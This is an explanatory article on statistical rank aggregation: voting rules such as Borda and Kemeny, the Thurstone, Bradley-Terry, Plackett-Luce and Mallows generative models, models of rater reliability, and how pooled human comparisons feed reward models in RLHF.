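# Aggregating rankings from many raters with generative models

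## The problem of combining many rankings into one

Rank aggregation combines several people's rankings of the same items into one ranking that represents them all. It comes up wherever people rank things differently. Members of an interview panel may disagree about job candidates, voters may disagree about politicians, and the people AI developers pay to compare chatbot answers often pick different ones. Raters, the people who do the ranking, are also called annotators, judges, assessors or voters in the literature, among other names.

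In the terms of *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (2025), the aim is a consensus ranking that is as consistent as possible with the input rankings by some specific criterion. Much hangs on the criterion. One way to settle it is to treat the task as statistical inference. A statistician writes down a generative model, that is, an account of how each rater's ranking arises from a hidden common order plus error, and then works backwards from the rankings to the order that best explains them. (The phrase has nothing to do with AI systems that generate text or images.)

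### Rankings and comparisons as data

A full ranking puts every item in order, without ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives three conditions for it: one of any two different items is above the other; if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C; and no item is above itself. Raters often supply less than this. A partial ranking covers only some of the items, typically a rater's top three or top ten. A pairwise comparison covers even less, since the rater sees two items and picks one. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, use all three kinds of data to estimate a hidden consensus ranking.

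A full ranking of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is six for four items and 45 for ten. But pairwise comparisons don't always form a ranking. A rater who judges pairs one at a time may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking fits all three answers.

Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, point out that people can rank New York, Chicago, San Diego and Nashville by population more easily and reliably than they can estimate the four populations. A ranking carries less detail than numerical estimates, but it still holds a good deal of information, since a rater who ranks ten items picks one of 3,628,800 possible orders.

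Taking the most common ranking is the most obvious way to combine rankings, but it fails when there are so many possible orders. The method works well for multiple-choice questions. On the game show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, the studio audience's most popular answer was right 91% of the time. Steyvers, Lee and colleagues tested the method on orderings in *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*. They gave 78 undergraduates 17 tasks of ten items each, such as sorting books by release date or US presidents by term of office. In 8 of the 17 tasks, no two students gave the same order, so all 78 orders tied for most common. Even on a task where students knew the material, arranging ten US states from west to east, they gave 70 different orders. The most common order, given by five students, had Ohio and Alabama reversed, while two other students got the whole list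 right.

Counting identical rankings discards nearly all the information in the data, because it treats a ranking with one error as no closer to the truth than a complete reversal.

### Kendall distance and the Borda count

The Kendall distance measures how close two rankings are by counting the pairs of items that they place in opposite order. Identical rankings have distance zero, and a ranking and its reverse have the maximum distance, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n items, or 45 for ten. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. In the states task, the students' distances from the true order ranged from 0 to 42, and the student at 42 had almost certainly worked from east to west. Other measures include Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved.

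To produce a combined ranking, the best-known simple procedure is the Borda count, which dates from 1781 and takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, a founder of voting theory. With n items, each rater's first choice gets n − 1 points, the second n − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The points go into a total for each item, and the totals give the order. An item's points from one rater are simply the number of items which that rater placed below it, so the Borda total counts all the pairwise contests the item wins across all raters. (Some researchers award n points down to 1. That adds the same amount to every item and leaves the order alone.)

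Suppose three raters rank four items as ABCD, ABDC and BACD.

| | Rater 1: ABCD | Rater 2: ABDC | Rater 3: BACD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Points for B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Points for C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Points for D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall distance from ABCD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three rankings differ, so none is the most common. The Borda count gives ABCD. Rater 2 disagrees with this order only on C and D, and rater 3 only on A and B. Its total distance from the three rankings is 2, lower than that of any other order, because at least two of the three raters agree with it on every pair.

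Reasonable procedures agree in a case this tidy, but they can disagree in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters, of whom three rank the candidates ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to C's 38. Yet C beats every rival head to head, defeating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An item that a majority prefers to each other item is called a majority winner, or Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued for electing it. Borda argued that margins should count, and B loses to C by only one vote while beating D 21 to 0. Voting theorists still disagree, and the votes cannot settle the question because both sides accept them.

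### What a generative model adds

Modeling how the votes were produced can break such a deadlock. A generative model assumes that the items have a hidden order, or that each item has a hidden number (its latent score) that determines the order. It also assigns a probability to each answer a rater might give, given the hidden order or scores. Inference then estimates the order from the raters' answers. The main families of models, Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Mallows, differ in how they assign these probabilities.

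*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) traces the oldest such rule to Condorcet, who proposed in the 18th century that a voter gets any pair of candidates in the right order with some fixed probability p, greater than one half. The three raters in the earlier example made six pairwise judgements each, 18 in total. If the true order is ABCD, they got 16 right and 2 wrong, which for p = 0.8 has probability proportional to 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2². If the true order is BACD, they got 15 right and 3 wrong, which is a quarter as probable.

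Each of these quantities is the likelihood of a hidden order, meaning the probability of the observed rankings if that order were the true one. The maximum likelihood estimate is the order with the highest likelihood, here ABCD. Under Condorcet's rule, each additional pair that a rater orders differently from the candidate order divides the likelihood by p/(1 − p), so the best order is the one with the smallest total Kendall distance from the raters. (Independent judgements of pairs can also produce circles, which are not rankings. Excluding them rescales every candidate order's likelihood equally, so the best order stays the same.) Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates. The economist Peyton Young solved the general case two centuries later, and his answer matched a voting rule that John Kemeny had already proposed.

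The likelihood alone can identify a winner, but it doesn't give the probability that the winner is correct. Calculating that also requires a prior, which is the probability of each order before seeing the data. *Ten quick tips to get you started with Bayesian statistics* (Gimenez, Royle and colleagues, 2025) gives the short form of Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The posterior is the probability of each order after taking the data into account. If all 24 orders of the four items are equally probable at the start, ABCD has a posterior probability of about 63%. ABDC and BACD have 16% each, BADC has 4%, and the other twenty orders share less than 2%. The top two items are therefore almost certainly A and B, but there is real doubt about which comes first. The Borda totals of 8 and 7 suggest this but don't quantify it.

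In Vitelli and colleagues' model, a prior centred on a particular ranking has the same effect as one extra, imaginary rater who submits that ranking. This helps show how much opinion the prior adds. In the small example, a prior that favours BACD as strongly as a real rater's vote would bring ABCD and BACD to an exact tie. An extra vote matters a lot with three raters but would hardly affect the result with three hundred.

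Some older voting rules correspond to a model of how raters err. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the Borda count, like every rule that awards fixed points for positions, is the maximum likelihood estimate under some model in which raters err independently and are all equally good. When the Borda count is used to pick a single winner, the model is that a rater is twice as likely to put the best item first as second, twice as likely to put it second as third, and so on. Some other rules have no such model. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that when a rule has one, people can ask whether raters really make mistakes that way and change the rule if they don't.

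### A correct order, or only preferences

The reasoning above assumed that a true order exists. Sometimes one does. The presidents served in one sequence, cities can be ranked by population, and a forecast of a league's final standings can be checked against the result. In such cases, raters disagree because they know different things, and aggregation pools their knowledge. Miller, Hemmer and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Rank Ordering Problems*, give the example of some people who know that the Congo is longer than the Paraná and others who know that the Paraná is longer than the Mekong. Together they can order all three rivers, even if none of them could alone. The gain depends on their errors being at least partly independent. If everyone has the same knowledge and the same gaps, a second rater adds nothing. For two options, a theorem that goes back to Condorcet shows that if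 raters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

In other cases there is no correct order, because people are reporting what they want, as when they rank fast-food restaurants or political parties. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Young, 1995) traces both ways of thinking through the history of voting theory. Modern social choice theory, following Kenneth Arrow, treats voting as a way to combine diverse preferences and values. Condorcet treated it as a way to combine information, because he thought voters would all agree on the best choice if they made no errors of judgement. When there is a correct order, a good method finds it often. When the rankings express preferences, a good method treats people fairly and produces a compromise they are better off with.

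The same arithmetic means different things depending on whether the items have a true order. Rater 3 answered BACD. If the letters are rivers to be ranked by length and the true order is ABCD, this rater has made a mistake about A and B, and an analyst who sees many such mistakes should give the rater less weight. If the letters are desserts, the distance of 1 measures how far the group's choice is from what this rater likes, and less weight gives the rater's taste less influence on the result. For rivers, the 63% is the probability that ABCD is correct, provided the error model is sound. Desserts have no correct order, so the 63% can't be that probability, and ABCD at best describes a typical taste. The three rankings look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs other information to decide which case applies.

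### Where language models come in

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a model to imitate good responses written by people. They then show raters two or more responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since people often find it much easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. Next, they use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives a response to a prompt a single score, with higher scores for the kinds of response raters preferred. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the standard practice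 is to fit the reward model to pooled judgements, which combines many people's comparisons into one scale of quality. Developers still use preference data, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists them among the material for reinforcement learning.

Some of these comparisons have a right answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of two responses to a question about who the president of South Africa is, one naming Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. A rater who chose Zuma would be wrong. Other comparisons are closer to matters of taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that the standard procedure assumes, for both kinds of comparison, that aggregation recovers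 the true signal when raters disagree. They think this is a fair approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and have a sound way to express them, as with many clear differences in quality. Some researchers apply the assumption much more widely. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison, even on a controversial topic, has a "latent true preference", which it estimates together with each rater's reliability. Under that assumption, if most raters like long answers, a rater who consistently prefers short ones will look unreliable.

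## Choosing a model of how one rater produces a ranking

Condorcet assumed that a voter's probability of ordering two candidates correctly is the same for every pair. Other assumptions can lead to different combined rankings. An analyst could estimate the probability of each order directly from the data for three items, which have only six possible orders, but ten items have far too many. Practical models instead compute all the probabilities from a few parameters, using an assumption about how the rater produces a ranking.

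Most models belong to one of three families. In Thurstone's model, the rater forms an inexact impression of each item and sorts the items by these impressions. In the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, the rater picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. Mallows's model has one central ranking, and a rater is less likely to produce rankings that are further from it. Unlike later models, the basic versions treat all raters as equally good.

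### Thurstone: an impression of each item, then sorting

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. Someone who compares the same two items on different occasions will sometimes give different answers, so the impression an item makes must vary. In Thurstone's model, an item's latent score is its place on the scale, set by the most common impression it makes. Individual impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around that score. A rater who compares two items reports whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment.

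Thurstone's law connects the scores to how often the rater prefers one item to the other:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the latent scores, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions of each item. The term x₁₂ converts the share of comparisons that item 1 wins into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 67% becomes 0.43 and 84% becomes 1. The correlation between the impressions of the two items is r. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both items, which makes r positive. A very good item can also make the one next to it look worse, which makes r negative.

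This general form has more unknowns than equations because each pair has its own r, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Cases III to V set r to zero, and Case V also makes all the spreads equal. This reduces the law in Case V to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂, in units of the common spread. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but it is what people usually mean by the Thurstone model.

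The law originally described one person judging the same pair many times. To apply it to a group in which each person judges a pair once, an analyst must assume that impressions are also normally distributed across people. Thurstone thought this assumption was probably safe for the weight of a cylinder but less certain for handwriting, where it would hold if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. This condition is important for rank aggregation because if half the raters love ornate handwriting and the other half hate it, their impressions of an ornate specimen form two separate clusters, and a single score between them doesn't match any rater's opinion.

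The model extends easily from pairs to full rankings. As Steyvers and colleagues describe it, each person draws one value for each item from that item's distribution and then sorts the values. The person will often misorder two items whose distributions overlap a lot, but will nearly always put an item far from the rest in the correct position.

Suppose three items A, B and C have latent scores of 1.22, 0.61 and 0, and every impression has a standard deviation of 1. A rater then prefers A to B two times in three, B to C equally often, and A to C about 81% of the time. The probability of the full ranking ABC is 0.380, and that of the complete reversal CBA is 0.047. These last two figures require an integral over all the impressions that would produce the ranking, since no simple formula gives them. The integral gets harder with each extra item, which for decades kept most researchers from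 using the model to analyse rankings of more than four items.

### Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce: choosing the best of what is left

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the integral. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same formula for tournament results in 1929. Each item has a positive weight w, and the probability that a rater prefers item i to item j is

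P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If u is the logarithm of w, the same probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)), the logistic function of the difference in latent scores. The Elo chess rating system uses this formula with a different scale.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived weights of this kind from his choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If diners choose soup twice as often as salad when those are the only starters, they should still do so after the restaurant adds a pâté, even if some diners switch to the pâté. Luce showed that when the axiom holds and every item has some chance of being chosen, each item must have a fixed weight, and the probability of choosing it from any set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set.

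Robin Plackett applied the rule to whole rankings in 1975. In the Plackett-Luce model, the rater chooses an item from the full set, removes it, chooses from the rest by the same rule, and continues until one item is left.

With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the rater puts A first with probability 4/7. B and C remain, with weights of 2 and 1, so B comes second with probability 2/3. The ranking ABC therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 0.381. For CBA, the rater chooses C first, with probability 1/7, and then B over A, with probability 2/6, which gives 1/21, or 0.048. The probabilities of the three orders with A above B add up to 2/3. This equals the Bradley-Terry probability for the pair, 4/(4 + 2), which does not depend on C's weight.

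These figures are very close to those from the Thurstone example because both models belong to the same class. *Model-based learning from preference data* (Liu, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) describes this class, which economists call random-utility models. A rater's momentary value for an item is the item's latent score plus random noise, and the ranking is the order of those values. Normal noise gives the Thurstone model. Gumbel noise, whose distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, gives Bradley-Terry for pairs and Plackett-Luce for rankings.

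A race between alarm clocks shows why adding Gumbel noise to scores and choosing items one at a time give the same distribution of rankings. Suppose each item has a clock whose ringing time is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a rate equal to the item's weight, and items are ranked in the order their clocks ring. The chance that a given clock rings first is its weight divided by the total. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so after each ring the same rule applies to the remaining clocks, which is the Plackett-Luce process. The negative logarithm of an item's ringing time is the logarithm of its weight plus Gumbel noise, so ranking items from earliest to latest ringing time is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest noisy score.

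The model can therefore apply even if a rater doesn't make a series of choices. If the rater forms impressions of all the items at once and then sorts the items by those impressions, the possible rankings have the same probabilities as under sequential choice, provided the noise has the right distribution. In that case, we can't tell from the rankings alone which process the rater used.

### Mallows: one central ranking

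The model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957 has no scores. It has a central ranking, a measure of distance between rankings, and a decay parameter θ that controls how tightly raters cluster round the centre. The probability of a ranking R is

P(R) = e^(−θ × distance from R to the centre) / Z

where Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of the top line over all possible rankings and makes the probabilities add up to one. (Liu and colleagues and Vitelli and colleagues write α/n in place of θ, with n as the number of items, so their parameter values are not directly comparable.)

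In a model with centre ABC, Kendall distance and a decay of 1, ABC is at distance 0. ACB and BAC each reverse one pair, BCA and CAB each reverse two, and CBA reverses all three. The normalising constant Z is therefore 1 + 2e⁻¹ + 2e⁻² + e⁻³ = 2.056. ABC has probability 1/2.056 = 0.486, and CBA has probability e⁻³/2.056 = 0.024.

With the Kendall distance, this is Condorcet's model in another form. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes a rater who judges the pairs one by one and starts over if the answers form a circle. The decay parameter is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is Condorcet's probability of getting a pair right, so a decay of 1 corresponds to a p of 0.73. Starting over makes items that are further apart in the central ranking harder to confuse, even though the rater is equally error-prone on every pair. If the central ranking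 is A, B, C, about a fifth of attempts end in a circle at this decay. The finished rankings still have A above B 73% of the time, but they have A above C 84% of the time, because many of the attempts that put C above A were circular and the rater discarded them.

The table gives all six probabilities under each model. It includes a second Mallows model with a decay of 0.69, which makes p equal to 2/3, so that neighbouring items are as easy to confuse as in the other examples.

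| Ranking | Thurstone, scores 1.22, 0.61, 0 | Plackett-Luce, weights 4, 2, 1 | Mallows, decay 0.69 | Mallows, decay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.486 |
| ACB | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| BAC | 0.213 | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| BCA | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| CAB | 0.074 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| CBA | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.024 |

The first three columns are so similar that an analyst would need several hundred rankings to tell them apart reliably. Their differences follow from the models' assumptions. Under Plackett-Luce, C moves to the top (CAB) more often than A drops to the bottom (BCA), because Gumbel noise produces more large overestimates than large underestimates. The Thurstone and Mallows models make the two equally likely. If a rater used the same weights to build the ranking from the bottom up, discarding the worst item at each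 step, the Plackett-Luce figures for CAB and BCA would swap.

The families differ more when the items are unevenly spaced in quality. If A and B are nearly equal and C is far worse, Plackett-Luce can represent this with weights such as 10, 9 and 1. The Mallows model can't, because its single decay parameter gives every pair of neighbours in the central ranking the same chance of being swapped.

The Mallows family is also flexible in another way, because the analyst chooses the distance. The options include Spearman's footrule and a variant that squares the number of places each item has moved before adding up. Another is the Cayley distance, which counts the fewest swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other when any two items may be swapped, not only neighbours. If the central ranking is ABC, a Mallows model with the Cayley distance makes the complete reversal, CBA, just as likely as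 BAC, because each is one swap away. That would be an odd model of someone judging quality, but it might suit a clerk who occasionally transposes two entries when copying out a list.

### How the model determines the voting rule

An analyst who chooses a model and reports the most likely order is in effect using a voting rule, because the votes then determine the result. The Mallows model with the Kendall distance and Condorcet's model both give the Kemeny ranking, which is the order with the smallest total distance from the raters' rankings. This ranking doesn't depend on the decay parameter, so the analyst can find it without knowing how accurate the raters are. Young (1988) argued in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet had already described this rule, but too unclearly for later scholars to follow.

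The best central order depends on how the model measures the distance between rankings. If the distance is the sum of the squared number of places each item has moved, the best central order sorts the items by average position, which is the Borda order. Mallows proposed both this version and the Kendall version, which counts reversed pairs, in 1957. They disagree about the 21-voter election in which B is the Borda winner and C the majority winner. The Kendall version gives CBDA, which contradicts 41 of the voters' 126 pairwise judgements, one fewer than BCDA. The squared version gives BCAD. Whether B or C wins therefore depends on whether a voter's mistakes are better described as reversed pairs or as misplaced candidates.

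The answer also depends on whether the goal is to find the most likely ranking or the item most likely to be the best, because that item need not top the most likely ranking. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) summarises Young's finding that, in a version of Condorcet's model, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely order at any level of noise, but the Borda winner is the item most likely to be the best when the noise is high enough. In the 21-voter election, for example, if all 24 orders are equally probable beforehand, each candidate's chance of being the best is proportional to the summed likelihoods of the six orders that start with that candidate. C is more likely than B to be the best if voters judge pairs correctly more than about 55% of the time, and B is more likely if they are less accurate than that. When each judgement is close to a coin toss,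 B's heavy win over D counts for more and C's one-vote win over B counts for less.

Some voting rules match no model of independent, equally good voters. Conitzer and Sandholm identified several by checking whether a candidate who wins in each of two groups of voters can lose when the groups merge. This can't happen if the rule reports the most likely winner, because that candidate has the highest likelihood in each group. Since the voters are independent, the likelihood for the merged group is the product of the two, so the same candidate must still win.

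The single transferable vote fails this test, because a candidate can win in two separate groups of voters and lose when the groups are combined. The rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, four voters in one group rank the candidates ABC, six rank them BAC and three rank them CAB. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 7 to 6. The other group is the same with B and C swapped, so A wins again. When the 26 voters are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first. Therefore, no model with independent and equally good voters can make this rule always choose the most likely winner.

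The method passes as a way to produce a full ranking, but the error model that Conitzer and Sandholm built for it is strange. Voters can jumble the candidates in all sorts of ways without making their rankings less probable, though they hardly ever put the worst candidate first. Four other well-known methods (Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs) fail both as ways to choose a winner and as ways to produce a ranking.

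Theory now almost completely answers which rules for choosing winners can be maximum likelihood estimates. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) combines Conitzer and Sandholm's test with a theorem that Young proved in 1975. Among rules that treat all candidates alike and don't jump abruptly as the votes shift, only those that award points for positions always keep the same winner when two groups that chose it are combined. No other rule of this kind can be the maximum likelihood estimate under any model with independent, equally good voters. Every points system sometimes passes over a majority winner, so people who insist on electing the majority winner need another justification.

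All of these results assume that raters vote independently. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without this assumption every rule passes the test, because each is a maximum likelihood estimate under a model in which voters cannot cast a set of votes on which the rule would be wrong. Real raters who read the same reviews or share the same misconception are not independent, so a rule that fails the test may still be sensible to use for them.

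### When the true noise is unknown

The most likely order is only as good as the noise model used to compute it, and Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) point out in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes* that the right model can be hard to identify even if one exists. One response is to look for rules that work under many noise models. Caragiannis and colleagues call a rule accurate in the limit if it is certain to find the true order given unlimited votes. They proved that this holds for every rule that returns the majority's order whenever the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, a large class that includes the Kemeny ranking. Their result applies whenever rankings become less likely as their Kendall distance from the true order grows, whether or not the decline is exponential.

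Under the Mallows model itself, the number of votes these rules need grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Ranking items only by how many first places they receive takes exponentially many votes, because it ignores the rest of each rater's ranking. With plenty of raters, the choice between sensible rules may therefore matter less than the disputes among voting theorists suggest, but a guarantee that assumes unlimited votes is not much help with only twelve raters.

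Procaccia, Shah and Zick use no probability model and treat errors as adversarial. They assume only that the raters' rankings are, on average, at most some distance t from the true order, and allow the errors to be as misleading as possible within that limit. Any order whose average distance from the rankings is at most t could therefore be the true order. Their rule returns the order whose greatest distance from any of these candidates is smallest.

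In an example with five raters, two vote for ABC and one each for ACB, BAC and CAB, and we assume the raters reverse at most 1.5 pairs on average. The average distance from the votes is 0.8 for ABC, 1.0 for ACB, 1.4 for BAC and more than 1.5 for the other three orders, which rules those three out. The rule picks ABC, which is at most one reversed pair from the true order.

If the votes are at most t pairs from the true order on average, the Kemeny ranking is always within 2t of the true order, and finding it doesn't require knowing t. The Kemeny ranking minimizes the average distance to the votes, so it is also within t of them on average, and the triangle inequality then puts it within 2t of the true order. No method can guarantee much better. If half the raters report the true order and half swap its top two items, the average error is half a pair, and the votes don't show which half is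 right. An analyst who guesses wrong has an order that is one pair, or 2t, from the truth. Adding more raters won't help if their errors are correlated, whereas it would under a probabilistic model with independent errors.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the worst-case rule on rankings by paid online workers. Each worker ordered four pictures by their number of dots, or four sliding-tile puzzles by how far they were from being solved. There were 40 sets of about 20 votes at each of four levels of difficulty. The rule's rankings were closer to the correct answer, by Kendall distance, than those of eleven established rules, including Borda and Kemeny. But the researchers gave it an advantage by supplying the true average error of each set of votes, which they could calculate only because they knew the answers. The rule still did best when given a moderate overestimate of that error, but it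 sometimes lost to other rules when given an underestimate.

### Deciding which model to use

The choice often depends on what the analyst wants to learn. A latent score shows how far apart two items are and allows predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. A central ranking gives only an order, but it also requires each position to go to exactly one item, a constraint that scores don't impose. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, twelve people looked at 20 potatoes and ranked them by weight. Most of them overestimated a potato labelled Q. The Mallows model with the Kendall distance wrongly placed Q fifth with high confidence, and because only one potato can be fifth, it had to place the next one, G, sixth. Plackett-Luce gave vaguer positions for nearly every potato. Q's score didn't constrain G's in the same way, so the model made the mistake with less confidence. The two models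 agreed well on the lightest potatoes, and both gave uncertain positions for several in the middle that differed by only a few grams. Liu and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate the methods, and a single set of potatoes can't show which model is more accurate.

The form of the data narrows the options. Bradley-Terry is the natural choice for separate pairwise comparisons because it allows a rater's answers to be circular, as when a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It needs enough comparisons to link all the items together. It also treats every comparison as independent, which is wrong for pairs extracted from a full ranking, since those can never be circular. Plackett-Luce models a full ranking as a series of choices and multiplies their probabilities. It handles a top-three list equally well, because the analyst can stop multiplying after the third choice. Mallows models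 can use pairwise answers by filling in an unobserved full ranking for each rater that agrees with them, but the basic method fails if a rater's answers are circular, because no ranking agrees with them all.

Computing time depends mainly on the number of items. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, though *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* lists several ways to get a good approximation. This hardly matters for small sets, and Procaccia and colleagues note that people struggle to rank more than about ten items. A computer can check every order of ten items, but twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion orders. The choice of distance also affects computing time. A short formula gives the normalising constant for the Kendall distance. For the footrule, Vitelli and colleagues relied on published counts that stop at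 50 items, and for squared differences the counts stop at 14. They had to approximate the constant for larger sets. Models with scores avoid searching through orders, which is a large part of why people use them when there are thousands of items.

Similar items are the main reason to distrust Plackett-Luce. A famous objection to the choice axiom goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu and is now usually illustrated with buses. A commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. We would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. But the axiom requires the odds of car against blue bus to stay even, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third.

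The same problem shows up in rankings. If two near-copies and another item have equal weight, Plackett-Luce predicts that a third of raters will rank the other item between the copies. Real raters would almost never do that, so counting such rankings is a quick way to check the model. A Thurstone model with independent errors has the same problem, and so does a Mallows model, to a degree that depends on the decay. Thurstone's original law can avoid it by including the correlation r, though this adds parameters to estimate. If a rater's impressions of the two copies rise and fall together, the copies stay next to each other in the ranking. The problem matters for reward models because a language model's responses to one prompt often include near-copies.

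Analysts can also test the axiom more formally, but the data often fall short. The direct test is whether the odds between two items change when others join the set. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* explains that Luce's original characterisation needs choices from every possible set of items, and ten items have 1,013 sets of two or more. Another version needs only pairs. For any three items, the chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons must equal the chance of preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, both chances are 4/45. Most surveys collect a mixture of sets that fits neither test, so the paper derives a condition for arbitrary collections of sets. Pairwise data can also pass the three-item test when the axiom fails. The commuter who is indifferent between each pair of vehicles passes it exactly, and the violation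 appears only when all three are on offer at once.

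## Allowing raters to differ in reliability

The basic models assume that every rater has the same amount of error, which is rarely true of real groups. When Steyvers and colleagues asked 78 students to order the Ten Commandments, the students' distances from the group's order formed two clusters. One was fairly close to the group's order, and the other peaked at a distance of 22. Randomly shuffling ten items gives an average distance of 22.5, so many of the students in the second cluster were probably guessing.

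To allow raters to differ in reliability, a model needs at least one extra parameter per rater, which measures that rater's reliability. It also needs an assumption about how unreliable raters behave, since a poor rater might know nothing, judge every item somewhat imprecisely, make occasional mistakes, or rank items in reverse order.

### Guessing

Steyvers and colleagues gave each student a hidden switch for each task. If the switch is on, the student's ranking comes from the common model, either Thurstone or Mallows. If it is off, all n! possible orders of the n items are equally likely. They inferred the switch's setting from the ranking.

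Suppose the Mallows version has ten items and a decay of 0.5, and that knowing and guessing have equal prior probability. A student at distance 10 from the central ranking is then about 16 times as likely to know something as to be guessing. At distance 20, guessing is about nine times as likely as knowing. The two are equally likely at a distance between 15 and 16, close to where the fitted model divided the students on the Ten Commandments. The Thurstone version classified 32% of students as guessers on that task but only 16% on the US presidents. Each task has its own switches, so a student who guessed at the commandments could still count in full on the presidents.

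A switch of this kind is all or nothing. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, apply it to single comparisons instead, because people rush or lose focus some of the time. A rater with quality q answers by the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(i over j) = q × wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ) + (1 − q) × ½

At a quality of 0.8, the rater pays attention to four comparisons in five.

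An inattentive rater may not be equally likely to choose either item. Someone in a hurry might always click on the left. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called FactorBT, which replaces the even odds with a personal bias towards irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen.

### A personal amount of error

A rater can also know something about every item but not very precisely. In the Thurstone model of Lee and colleagues, everyone's impressions of an item centre on the same latent score, but each rater has a personal error width σⱼ, the standard deviation of that rater's impressions. The chance that rater j puts A above B is

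P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (σⱼ√2))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With the latent scores used earlier (1.22 for A, 0.61 for B and 0 for C), a rater with a width of 1 prefers A to B 67% of the time. A width of 0.5 raises this to 81%, and a width of 3 lowers it to 56%. The vague rater still gets the easier pair, A and C, right 61% of the time, so this rater's answers are worth something.

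In their earlier model, Steyvers and colleagues attached the widths to items, which captures a different kind of uncertainty that all raters share. For example, nearly all their students knew that Maine was the easternmost state on the list, but many mixed up the states in the middle.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, write the same idea as a scale γ that divides the noise. Normal noise gives the formula above, with γ equal to 1/σⱼ. Gumbel noise gives a Bradley-Terry model in which each rater multiplies the score differences by a personal factor:

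P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

A scale of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and a scale of 0 gives a coin toss. The formula already assumes that the rater sorts items by noisy impressions of them, so it extends to full rankings without any new assumption.

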